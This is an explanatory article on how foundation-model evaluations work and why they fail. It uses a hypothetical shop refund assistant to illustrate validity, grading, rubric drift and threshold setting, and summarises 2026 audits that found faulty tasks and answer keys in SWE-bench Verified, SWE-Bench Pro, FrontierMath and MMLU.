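# Evaluating foundation models in practice: why scoring methods fail and how to make them reliable

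## What an evaluation consists of and what its score claims

A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on broad data, generally at large scale, and that developers can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The term and this definition come from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). The language models behind chatbots, coding assistants and customer-service software are the best-known examples. An evaluation tests such a model, or a product that contains one. It consists of tasks, a way of running them, and rules that turn the system's behaviour into scores. Companies use the scores to choose between models, decide whether a new version is fit for release, and notice when a product has got worse. Regulators and researchers use them to follow what AI systems can do and where they are dangerous.

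In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft guide to one common type of evaluation. NIST wrote in the accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

### Why ordinary software tests do not carry over

A programmer testing a tax calculator can enter an income and compare the result with the correct figure. Software engineers call whatever determines if a test passes or fails a "test oracle", and one is usually easy to find for conventional programs. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes the difficulty with testing agents, which are language models that work through a job in several steps and use tools such as search engines or databases. An agent can give different acceptable responses to the same request, so a test has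 to accept all of them and still catch real failures.

Scoring is hard partly because a model can explain a refused refund in thousands of ways, many of them good, and a word-for-word comparison with one reference answer would fail nearly all of them. Occasionally a system also finds a better answer than the one the designers had in mind. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes how the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 solved a flight-booking problem by finding a loophole in the airline's policy. The solution left the customer better off but failed under the benchmark's rules.

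The output also changes from one run to the next. Developers can reduce this variation by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, but some remains even at zero. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, attributes some of the remaining variation to the way providers process many users' requests in batches.

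This matters even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts in families of four close variants. One prompt asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated runs and across the variants in a family, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. The lower figure combines inconsistency between runs with sensitivity to small changes in the question, but users of a product will run into both.

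Finally, a foundation model, unlike a tax calculator, has no specification, because its maker does not know what people will do with it. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), for example, did passably on many tasks for which nobody had explicitly trained it. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), a column in the magazine *IEEE Computer*, adds that new applications appear faster than anyone can build benchmarks for them. The model may also change after testing. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) points out that providers update their models frequently, sometimes without renaming them. Much of the testing therefore falls to whoever builds a product with the model.

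### The model and the product around it

The AI Act, the European Union's main statute on AI, distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A model is an essential component of a system, but it needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become one.

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications*, divide the product into three layers. The outer shell holds the interfaces, the connections to tools, and the code that retries failed requests. The middle layer assembles the model's input from the user's message, the product's standing instructions and any documents the software has retrieved. The core is the model itself. Ordinary software tests work well on the shell, need rethinking for the middle layer, and largely fail at the core. Faults in one layer can also cause failures in another. For example, a formatting error in the shell can garble the assembled text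 and make a good model produce nonsense.

In this invented example, an online shop has a chat assistant that decides refund requests. The assistant runs on a language model that the shop rents from an AI company. The shop has added written instructions, a searchable copy of its refund policy, and tools for looking up an order, paying a refund or handing the case to a member of staff. The policy allows a refund on any unused item within 30 days of delivery and on a faulty item within a year. To test the assistant, the shop has written 200 tasks, each a refund request with a definite answer under the policy.

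A published score for the rented model covers only one part of the assistant. If the assistant wrongly turns a customer down, the model may be at fault, but the search may instead have fetched last year's policy, or the order tool may have swapped the day and month in the delivery date. A better model will not fix either of those errors. *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (Jabbour, Chang et al., 2025) similarly distinguishes laboratory evaluation, which uses standard benchmarks to compare models fairly, from evaluation of one practical use in its real workflow. It stresses the workflow because an AI system's output may be just one piece of evidence among several, or a draft decision that a person then confirms or revises. A shop whose staff review every refund before it is paid can tolerate errors that would be expensive if the assistant paid refunds by itself.

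### One trial, from input to score

A **task** is a single test case with a defined input and a success criterion. In one of the shop's 200 tasks, the input is a message from a customer who says their kettle has stopped heating and asks for a refund, along with an order record showing that the $40 kettle was delivered 45 days ago. The 30 days have passed, but the kettle is faulty and still within its year. The success criterion is therefore a single $40 refund and a reply that tells the customer about it without saying anything untrue.

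The **harness** is the software that runs the tasks, records what happens and scores the results. It loads a fresh copy of the order database, so that nothing left over from an earlier run can affect this one, and passes the customer's message to the assistant. Each attempt the assistant makes at the task is a **trial**.

On its own, the model only produces text. The **scaffold** is the software around it that supplies instructions and tools and lets it act as an agent. In the kettle trial, the scaffold sends the model the shop's instructions, the message and a list of available tools. The model first outputs a request to look up the order. The scaffold carries out the lookup and sends back the result, the model requests the section of the policy on faulty goods, and this continues until the model has requested the payment and written a reply. Anthropic also calls the scaffold an "agent harness",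 which is confusing because the scaffold is part of the product under test, while "harness" on its own refers to part of the test.

The **transcript** is the complete record of the trial, including every message, tool call and intermediate result. It differs from the **outcome**, which is the state of things when the trial ends. For example, a transcript can end with a message that a refund is on its way even though the database contains no refund.

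A **grader** scores the trial, and it can be code, an AI judge or a person. Code checks facts that a program can look up, such as the amount of the refund. It is cheap to run and scores the same answer the same way every time, but it rejects good answers that its author did not anticipate. An AI judge is a language model that scores the reply against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. It can handle free text, but it makes errors that somebody has to measure. Human graders, often specialists in the subject, are slow and expensive, and teams use their judgements to check the other graders.

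For the kettle, code confirms that the database holds one refund of $40, and an AI judge reads the reply. The shop counts the trial as a pass only if both graders pass it. It could instead have given partial credit, for example to an assistant that recognised the fault but botched the payment. The harness records the result and moves on to the other 199 tasks. All 200 tasks together make up the **suite**. If 172 trials pass, the score is 86%. A benchmark is a suite published so that people can compare many models on it. Usage varies, and many authors write "benchmark" or "eval" for any of these things.

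### Validity and reliability

That 86% could mislead the shop if the test is low in validity or reliability, two terms from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) defines validity as the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures, and reliability as the degree to which repeating the measurement gives the same result.

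A test can give repeatable results without measuring what it is meant to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes an audit of ten popular agent benchmarks in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline-booking tasks. Repeating that test would give 38% again, because an agent that does nothing always behaves the same way, but the score does not measure skill at booking flights. The shop's test could have the same flaw. Suppose the right decision in 76 of its 200 tasks is to refuse, and the only grader is code that checks whether the correct amount of money left the account. An assistant that had crashed would then score 38% every time.

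Agreement between graders, a popular sign of quality, is evidence only of reliability. Many agent tests use a second language model to play the customer. Caban argues that if this simulated customer behaves like no real one, even perfect agreement between raters is only agreement about distorted conversations.

"Reliable" can also describe the system being tested. A reliable assistant succeeds consistently, which is the property Kelly and colleagues set out to measure. A reliable test can accurately show that an assistant succeeds inconsistently.

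*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats validity as a property of how a score is interpreted or used, rather than of the benchmark itself, a view that goes back to the educational-measurement scholar Michael Kane. On this view, the first step in establishing validity is to state the inference one wants to draw. The shop's 86% might be good evidence that the assistant applies the written policy correctly to clearly worded requests, but poor evidence that it can cope with the shop's customers. The international network's guide distinguishes construct validity (whether the test measures the intended concept) from external validity (whether the results carry over to real conditions). Published tests often fall short on construct validity. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites an audit by Bean and colleagues of 445 capability benchmarks, nearly all of which had weaknesses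 in how they defined the concept, turned it into tasks or supported their claims.

### From a score to a decision

Suppose the AI company releases a new model. The shop runs the suite again with the new model in the assistant, and 180 trials pass instead of 172, raising the score from 86% to 90%. The shop now has to decide whether to switch.

The number alone is not enough to determine that. Whether 90% is excellent or merely good depends on circumstances, as Manheim notes in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*. Educational testers have long faced the same gap. A university that admits a foreign student based on an English test relies on a series of assumptions linking the student's test performance to the decision to admit. *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (2024) describes these assumptions as building on one another. Kane's framework, which *On Degrees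 of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) applies to language models, divides the design and use of a test into seven components and requires a reason, backed by evidence, for each step from one to the next. Five assumptions are enough for the shop's case.

The suite has to measure what the shop cares about, which is wrong payouts and customers who give up and go elsewhere. If every task in the suite is a single, polite message but a third of real customers argue back, the new model's gain may be in a part of the job that was never a problem.

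The tasks have to be sound. If the shop changed its return period in March and twelve answer keys still follow the old rule, an assistant that correctly applies the current policy will fail those tasks.

The graders have to be accurate. An AI judge that tends to pass long, courteous replies, even when they misstate the policy, will favour whichever model writes them.

The set-up has to be fair, and treating both models identically does not guarantee that. The shop may have spent months adjusting its instructions to suit the old model, and the new one might do much better with different wording. According to the international network's guide, a prompt that works badly on a given model reveals little about what that model could do.

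The difference also has to be larger than chance alone would produce. The two scores differ by eight tasks, and two runs of the same assistant could differ by as much.

If one assumption is false, the conclusion fails, however well the others hold. Caban tries to express this as a formula, V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃, in which the three factors stand for the validity of the tasks, the simulated users and the grading. An evaluation that loses 30% of the valid signal at the first stage, 20% at the second and 25% at the third keeps at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42%. The formula is probably not usable for actual calculations. Caban calls it a conceptual bound, not a theorem, the multiplication treats the three losses as independent, and the grading factor could not be measured in any of the five benchmark configurations Caban examined. Caban's practical advice to check the tasks before measuring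 how well the graders agree is sounder, because careful grading cannot correct a biased set of tasks.

Manheim warns against the opposite error too. People who dismiss imperfect evaluations still have to decide, and they end up deciding on impressions.

How much evidence the shop needs depends on what it wants to conclude. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that broader claims need stronger evidence, and *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* also summarises their argument. Choosing between two models requires only a fairly narrow claim, and some faults in the test partly cancel out, because a wrong answer key will often make both models fail the same task. But to let the assistant pay refunds without staff watching, the shop needs to know how often the assistant is actually wrong, and every wrong answer key and misjudged reply directly affects that figure.

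## Deciding what to measure for a particular product

Published benchmark scores are a sensible way to shortlist models before a team writes its own tests. But they are rarely enough to tell whether a model suits a product, even when the benchmark covers the same sort of work.

SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 problem reports from open-source Python projects. A model's fix passes if it satisfies the project's automated tests, whereas in a real project a maintainer would also read it. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written fixes, most of which had passed the tests, and 47 human-written fixes that their projects had once accepted. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each fix. They approved only 68% of the human-written fixes, but even after an adjustment for that strictness,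 they would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. Some were untidy, some broke other code and some did not solve the problem. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and had one attempt each, with no chance to revise, so maintainers might reject fewer passing fixes if the models were newer or could respond to review comments.

A newer model with better published results can be worse at the task a product needs it for. Olson, in *Why Custom Evals Matter for Production LLMs*, describes an app that taught young children to pronounce letter sounds. When OpenAI released a new audio model, the team tested it on more than 500 recordings from real classrooms. The new model did better on some sounds and worse on others, and the team decided not to switch. The team also discovered from the recordings that noise-reducing microphones were filtering out sounds like /k/ and /p/, a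 problem that better headsets fixed. Olson's company sells evaluation tools and the account gives no accuracy figures, so it is more an illustration than evidence.

### Construct validity in published benchmarks

The "construct" in construct validity is a quality that nobody can measure directly, such as intelligence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two classic checks for construct validity. Different tests of mathematical reasoning should give high scores to broadly the same models (convergent validity). Their scores should also correlate more closely with each other than with scores on tests of something else (discriminant validity). If scores on a maths test correlate as closely with reading scores as with other maths scores, the test may mostly be measuring reading.

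*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the audit of 445 benchmarks mentioned earlier, started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189. A language model screened out off-topic papers, leaving 522, and reviewers read these and kept 445. A team of 29 experts answered a fixed set of questions about each benchmark, covering what its creators wanted to measure, which tasks they chose, how they scored the answers and what evidence they gave for their claims.

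Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the quality they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions covered contested ideas such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their tasks from whatever data was easy to get. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just over half (53.4%) gave any evidence of construct validity.

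These percentages are approximate. Most papers had one main reviewer, and when a second reviewer independently assessed 46 of them, agreement was only moderate (0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper.

Convenient tasks can distort a score in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Students sit it without calculators, so the problems use numbers that are easy to work with, and a model's score would not predict how it copes with larger ones. GSM8K, a popular set of school maths word problems, tests reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as reasoning. Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid test of school maths, but say its creators should have explained more clearly how such problems relate to logical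 reasoning in general. A shop that chose a model for its "reasoning" score on GSM8K would be relying on two weak assumptions, that the score reflects logical reasoning in general and that logical reasoning predicts how well the model handles refund policy.

### From a quality to a threshold

A team testing one product has an easier job than the creator of a general benchmark, because it only has to define success for that product. It can start with the decision it needs to make. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes a system that warns developers when they have accidentally published a password or key. GitHub wanted to use a language model to remove false alarms, and had to decide whether the system would still catch enough real secrets. The team made the reduction in false alarms its main measure and limited how many real secrets the system could miss. It also set limits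 for speed, cost and reliability. A version that removed many more false alarms but missed too many secrets did not advance. The final version cut false alarms by 95% on the test data and stayed within the limit on missed secrets.

The shop is deciding whether to let its refund assistant pay refunds without staff watching. It next needs to name the qualities that matter for that decision. "Helpful" is too vague to test. The assistant needs to pay customers who are entitled to a refund, refuse those who are not, and report accurately what it has done.

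Each quality then needs evidence that someone can observe. The order database shows whether the assistant paid. A grader can check truthfulness by comparing every statement in the reply with the order record and the policy. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of documentation templates for teams that use AI judges, recommends writing down the concept, the criteria that stand in for it, and what those criteria leave out. The shop's criteria leave out customers who give up halfway through the conversation. *LLJ Cards* also warns against letting the judge's capabilities determine what a team measures. An AI judge can easily score politeness, but that is a poor reason for the shop to make it a main measure.

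The last step is to set a threshold, and a single pass rate is a poor basis for one. Suppose again that 76 of the shop's 200 tasks call for a refusal and 124 call for a refund. Two versions of the assistant each fail 28 tasks, always by making the wrong refund decision, so both score 86%. Only 10% of real customers' requests call for a refusal.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly paid, out of 76 | 4 (5%) | 20 (26%) |
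| Wrongly refused, out of 124 | 24 (19%) | 8 (6%) |
| Score on the suite | 86% | 86% |
| Expected score with real customers | 82% | 92% |

The last row weights each version's two error rates by the real mix of requests. For version A, this gives 1 − (0.10 × 4/76 + 0.90 × 24/124) ≈ 0.82.

Version B looks much better on that row, but it pays a quarter of the claims it should refuse. If customers noticed, more of them would make such claims, and the 10% figure would no longer hold. The shop could therefore start by setting a limit on wrong payouts. If its own staff wrongly pay 8% of the claims that the policy excludes, 8% is a reasonable limit for the assistant, and only version A meets it.

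Version A still turns away almost a fifth of the customers who are owed money, so the shop should not let it refuse anyone by itself. The shop could let version A pay refunds automatically and send every proposed refusal to staff, who would then handle about 270 of every 1,000 requests instead of all of them. The shop could not have found this arrangement from the 86% alone. It should also set the ceiling before it runs the test, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose a number that its favourite version meets.

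### Putting together a first suite

Anthropic recommends that a team with no tests begin with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. Early in development, each change to a product tends to have a large effect, so a small suite is enough to show it. Bug reports, customer support messages, and the checks developers already do by hand before a release are good sources of tasks. Anthropic suggests starting with the failures that hurt users most.

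A product that nobody uses yet has no failures to collect. In *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, Chowdhury and Kumar suggest starting with red teaming, in which people try to make the system fail, and adding benchmarks once it is clear what needs measuring. They run organisations that provide evaluations, but this order makes sense whoever does the evaluating.

Complaints, however, mostly reveal one kind of mistake, because customers who were wrongly refused a refund write in, while those who were wrongly paid one mostly keep quiet. If the shop built its suite only from complaints, every task would call for a refund, and the team could raise the score by making the assistant pay everybody. To find refunds that were wrongly paid, the team has to look through the shop's payment records.

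Anthropic met the same difficulty when it added web search to its Claude app. The company wanted Claude to search when necessary and otherwise answer from its training. Its tests therefore included questions that need a search, such as what the weather is like, and questions that do not, such as who founded Apple. The company revised both the instructions and the tests many times to get the balance right. The shop likewise needs to test its refund assistant on cases that should go to staff and on similar-looking cases that should not.

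Past decisions are useful material for test tasks, but they aren't reliably correct. GitHub found that developers dismissed some security alerts because the alerts were false, and others because they had already replaced the password, accepted the risk or just wanted to get on with their work. Likewise, a shop's records will include goodwill refunds to customers who had no right to them. Someone has to check such cases against the policy before they become tasks. GitHub used invented examples only to supplement realistic data, filling gaps such as unusual formatting or a harmless string near the one the model was supposed to assess.

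Each task also needs a criterion clear enough that two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict. Suppose a customer returns a jumper on day 20 and mentions having tried it on. The policy covers unused items, and one member of staff would give a refund while another would refuse. The assistant's answer cannot be marked right or wrong until the shop decides what "unused" means. Anthropic also suggests checking whether the experts could pass the task themselves.

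A suite of past failures can show whether a change helped, but it gives a poor estimate of how often the product fails, because the team chose the tasks for being difficult. To estimate the failure rate, *Task-to-Model Optimization for Enterprise LLM Coding Assistants* (2026) recommends sampling tasks in proportion to real traffic, with a spread of difficulty within each type and more weight for the work that costs the most. A proportional sample of 50 refund requests would contain only about five that call for a refusal, which seems to conflict with the advice to balance the suite. The shop can keep the suite balanced if it records the two error rates separately and reweights them, as in the table above.

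### Evidence for other kinds of product

The three steps are the same for any product, but the evidence differs. For agents that write code, the natural evidence is whether the program runs and passes its tests. If the task is to fix a login page that accepts empty passwords, a test can submit one and confirm that the page rejects it. The maintainers' reviews show why passing tests is not enough for code that people will have to keep working with. Anthropic says teams usually add a rubric for code quality, which an AI judge applies.

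In a conversation, how the agent treats the customer is part of the product. In Anthropic's example, an agent handles a refund. Graders check that the refund went through, that it was no more than $100, and that the conversation took at most ten turns. An AI judge assesses whether the agent explained the outcome clearly, showed sympathy and based its answer on the policy it had looked up. The example also requires the agent to verify the customer's identity. Anthropic generally advises against prescribing an agent's steps, because agents often find good approaches that the designers did not expect, but a refund paid without an identity check would be a failure even if the right person received the money.

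Research agents are harder to test. Experts can disagree about whether a report is comprehensive, and the right answer may change when the web pages do. The standard also depends on the purpose, since a quick market survey needs less rigour than an investigation before a company takeover. Anthropic suggests checking separately whether the agent's sources support its claims, whether the report contains the facts that any good answer must include, and whether the sources are authoritative or just the first ones the agent found. If a question has one correct answer, such as a company's revenue in a given quarter, the agent's answer only needs to be compared with the correct figure.

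Some agents operate ordinary software by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. A confirmation page does not prove that an order exists, so WebArena, a benchmark of browser tasks, also checks the website's database. OSWorld, which covers a whole computer, inspects files, settings and databases after the agent finishes. Efficiency may deserve its own tests. When Anthropic developed its browser agent, it tested whether the agent chose a suitable way to read each page. Extracting the text works well for summarising a Wikipedia article, but on a crowded shopping page a screenshot uses much less of the model's capacity.

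### When the criteria change during grading

All of this requires a team to say what it wants before it sees what the system does, and *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) found that people often cannot do this.

EvalGen is a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. GPT-4 reads the developer's instructions to the model and suggests criteria, such as a maximum length. The developer can edit, delete or add criteria, and choose whether code or an AI judge applies each one. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion. Meanwhile, the developer marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, and for each criterion EvalGen keeps the candidate that agrees best with those marks. A report card shows the share of bad outputs the checks catch and the share of good outputs they wrongly fail.

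Shankar and colleagues first compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier tool that chooses criteria without human help. On descriptions of 100 Amazon products, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad outputs, while SPADE's nine caught 49%. Both sets wrongly failed 39% of the good outputs. On information extracted from 84 medical conversations, EvalGen's three checks and SPADE's five each caught only 33% of the bad outputs. Having people choose the criteria led to fewer and sometimes better checks, but they still made many errors.

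Nine practitioners who had built products with language models then tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each, thinking aloud. They worked with a system that read 100 tweets, picked out up to three well-known people or things from each, and described them in a sentence. Eight of the nine were pleased with the criteria EvalGen suggested.

Participants' criteria changed as they marked the outputs, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Some participants added a criterion when they came across a new kind of mistake, and others reinterpreted one they already had. Two had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require this only of most names. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant did not want Nike extracted at all, while another wanted the name without the symbol. Both ended up with the same check, which looked for the #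 character and so suited only the second person. Another participant gave bad marks to outputs that seemed acceptable, to be consistent with earlier marks. Asked on a seven-point scale whether the final checks matched their marks, participants gave answers from 1 to 6, with an average of 3.8.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, because participants were adapting them to the outputs they saw, and new outputs keep arriving. They compare this to judges refining a legal standard as new cases come in. But the study was short, and the participants were testing somebody else's product. Someone who has applied a refund policy for years may start with much firmer criteria.

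### Whether to fix the rubric in advance

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) tested people who did have such experience. Five dietitians and five maths teachers wrote criteria for an AI's answers in their own field, first after reading only the request and again after reading three answers. Ten people who had used such services and five language models did the same.

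The experts set many criteria before they saw any answers. One dietitian wanted recommended cereals to have less than 20% of the recommended daily amount of added sugar and at least 10% of the daily amount of fibre. But the experts' criteria also drifted once they saw the answers. One answer recommended diets that a dietitian considered potentially harmful, so the dietitian added a rule against them. Other additions were about layout and tone, and many described features of the answers the experts had just seen. The three groups' criteria became more alike at this stage.

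Szymanski and colleagues therefore ask how much of this drift is real learning and how much resembles overfitting, in which a statistical model fits its training examples too closely. The same doubt applies to the two EvalGen participants who relaxed their rule from "all" to "most". They may have realised that the original rule was too strict or got used to the model's mistakes.

A team that fixes its rubric before seeing any outputs will miss failures it did not foresee, but if it keeps adapting the rubric, it may end up approving whatever its system does. Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria first, without seeing outputs, and then review outputs slowly for errors and omissions. Ordinary users can contribute their views on clarity and layout during usability testing, and language models can draft basic checks that the output follows the request. This arrangement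 is plausible but untested, and the study did not examine whether the resulting criteria make scores more reliable.

Later tools rely more on learning criteria from examples. Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, watched 12 practitioners refine an AI's scores for things such as essays and job applications, and found that they discovered their criteria gradually. Their system, Attune, compares records in pairs, turns the comparisons into scores, and works out criteria and rules that explain the scores. Users can edit all of these. In another study, eight specialists in fields such as law and healthcare quickly came to trust the criteria. This is encouraging but also mildly worrying, because criteria derived from a set of examples can reflect that set's quirks.

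*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) builds a rubric from experts' comments on drafts. Repeated refinement made the rubrics cover more of what the experts cared about, but in some fields it also added excessive or inappropriate criteria. Overall agreement with a reference rubric improved in four of the six fields.

The shop should separate the criteria that come from its policy from those that describe a good reply. Staff should not change who is entitled to a refund because of what the assistant writes, but they can reasonably revise their view of what makes a clear explanation as they read more replies. Whenever they change a criterion, they should note why, and be more suspicious of a change that makes the test easier than of one that catches a new kind of failure. They then need to mark the earlier replies again under the new wording so that all the labels follow the same standard. Staff can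 check whether the final rubric works on other replies by trying it on a fresh batch that nobody used while revising it. A new model may fail in new ways that require another revision, in which case the shop has to score the old model under the revised rubric too before comparing them.

### Standard suites and custom ones

A custom suite fits the product, but its scores are of little use to anyone else. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026) describes 852 tasks built from one company's real sessions with AI agents. They are probably an excellent guide to that company's work, but the results may not hold for other organisations. The company cannot release the full set because it contains internal documents, so outsiders cannot check the tasks or run their own models on them.

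Custom suites also duplicate a lot of effort. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that good public benchmarks are a public good that nobody has enough incentive to supply, so each company pays for its own private tests. This criticism of the industry is fair, but it does not help a company that has to choose a model now.

Standard suites let readers compare many models with almost no effort, but a long list of them contains less information than it seems to. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest. The typical error was below 15% for 35 of 49 benchmarks. A team that has seen a model's results on a few broad benchmarks will therefore often learn little from another one. It would learn more from a small test of its own, because rankings can change with the data. *Exploring Differences Between Tabular Enterprise Data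 and Public Benchmarks* (2026) found that models ranked very differently on company data than on public data, although it tested models that make predictions from tables, not language models.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) offers four questions for anyone looking at a public score. The first is how old the tasks are compared with the model's training data, since the model may already have seen them. The second is how well the tests reject wrong answers. The third is who produced the score, with what software and on what mix of tasks. The fourth is what result the same procedure gives on the team's own past work. For a software team, this means taking changes it has already accepted, restoring the code to its state before each change and giving the agent the original request.

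The shop can do the equivalent with old refund requests. It might use public scores to pick three models, then run each on 50 requests whose answers staff have checked. The models should run inside the shop's own scaffold, with its instructions, policy search and order tools. *Task-to-Model Optimization for Enterprise LLM Coding Assistants* warns that pass rates from single messages sent to a bare model may not carry over to the product.

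## Finding and removing faulty tasks and answer keys

A suite can cover the right work and still contain tasks whose scoring marks good work as wrong or bad work as right. Any team that writes its own tasks should expect a few faulty ones. In 2026, audits found many even in benchmarks written by specialists and checked by other specialists.

### Kinds of fault

EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) gives an example of a wrong answer key in MMLU, a popular benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The question is how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. According to the key, both fall. But GDP measures what a country produces, so buying an import does not reduce it, and a model that answers correctly is marked wrong.

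Other tasks leave out information that the system needs. Anthropic describes an example in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical tasks that agents do from a command line. If a task requires a script but doesn't specify where to save it, and the tests check only one location, an agent can write a good script and still fail.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task to make a diagram-drawing tool take account of type labels in Python code. The tests import a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a working fix that gives its function a different name fails. Truong's *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* describes a simpler case, in which a grader rejects "4.00" because the answer key has "4".

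Lenient tests have the opposite effect. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* calls tests "low-coverage" when they check only part of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass. The refund shop would have this problem if its code checked that $40 had left the account but not that the money went to the right customer.

Finally, a model may have seen a task or its solution during training, which researchers call contamination. The model can then pass from memory, even if the task's wording and tests are flawless.

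The repair depends on the fault. If only the answer key is wrong, the team can correct it and regrade the existing transcripts. If the task lacks information, the team has to add it and run every system on the new version. A contaminated task usually needs replacing.

### Four audits from 2026

OpenAI audited two coding benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, audited its own FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder looked for wrong answer keys in MMLU.

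| Benchmark | Tasks examined | Reviewers | Faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (February) | 138 of 500, all ones that a model often failed | At least six engineers per task | 82 (59.4%) |
| FrontierMath (June) | 350 | AI-assisted review, then people | 147 (42%) |
| SWE-Bench Pro (July) | 731, narrowed to 286 by an automatic filter | AI agents and a researcher; separately, five engineers per task | 200 (27.4%) or 249 (34.1%) |
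| MMLU (December) | 5,406, narrowed to 69 by comparing 12 models | The two researchers and other experts | 63 wrong keys, 6 cases unresolved |

The percentages are not comparable, because the audits chose their tasks differently. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI examined only the tasks that o3, one of its older models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The 82 flawed tasks are 59.4% of that selection but 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The share for the whole benchmark could be higher, since the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. In 49 of the flawed tasks, the tests required a particular implementation detail. In 26, they checked for things that were not in the description, and seven had other problems.

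SWE-bench Verified was already a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench. In 2024, three experts independently checked each of 1,699 tasks from the original, and OpenAI kept 500. At least 82 of those 500 were still faulty.

In February, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Five months later it audited that benchmark too. An automatic filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running the tests and inspecting the project's files, and a researcher made the final decision. Engineers reviewed the same tasks separately and judged more of them faulty. They formed their own view from the description, tests and reference solution before they looked at the AI analysis, which makes their higher count more credible. OpenAI estimated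 that about 30% of the tasks were faulty and withdrew its recommendation.

OpenAI blames the way people build such benchmarks. The tasks come from the history of open-source projects, where developers often settle the details in long discussions and write tests for one specific change. They didn't design those tests to accept every other good solution. A company that turns its own past code changes into tasks will have the same problem.

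Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath's problems, most of which would take a researcher in the field several hours. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives a higher final count, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, leaving 338.

Yue and Vance looked for wrong answer keys by giving MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They picked out the 69 questions on which all 12 models gave the same answer and the key had a different one. They could resolve 63 of these, and the key was wrong in every case. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of the 63. Of the other two questions, one had no fully correct option, and experts preferred a different answer on the other. An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux,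 had already caught 34 of the 63 errors, so 29 were new. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), which presented that review, estimated that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors of some kind.

A model can even be right when the specialist who set the problem is wrong. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, most of which would take a world expert up to a day. They at first marked several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as wrong. When they checked with the experts who had set the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and in every such case Astra's answer was correct. Its final score was 49 out of 50. With so few problems, each wrong key would have lowered that score by two percentage points.

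### What the repairs did to scores and rankings

FrontierMath scores rose across the board after the corrections, while the order of the models stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) presented the new version as showing a significant increase in AI's mathematical ability. Some of that increase must come from fairer marking, since the same model can score higher on the new version. A chart that mixes scores from the two versions would therefore overstate progress.

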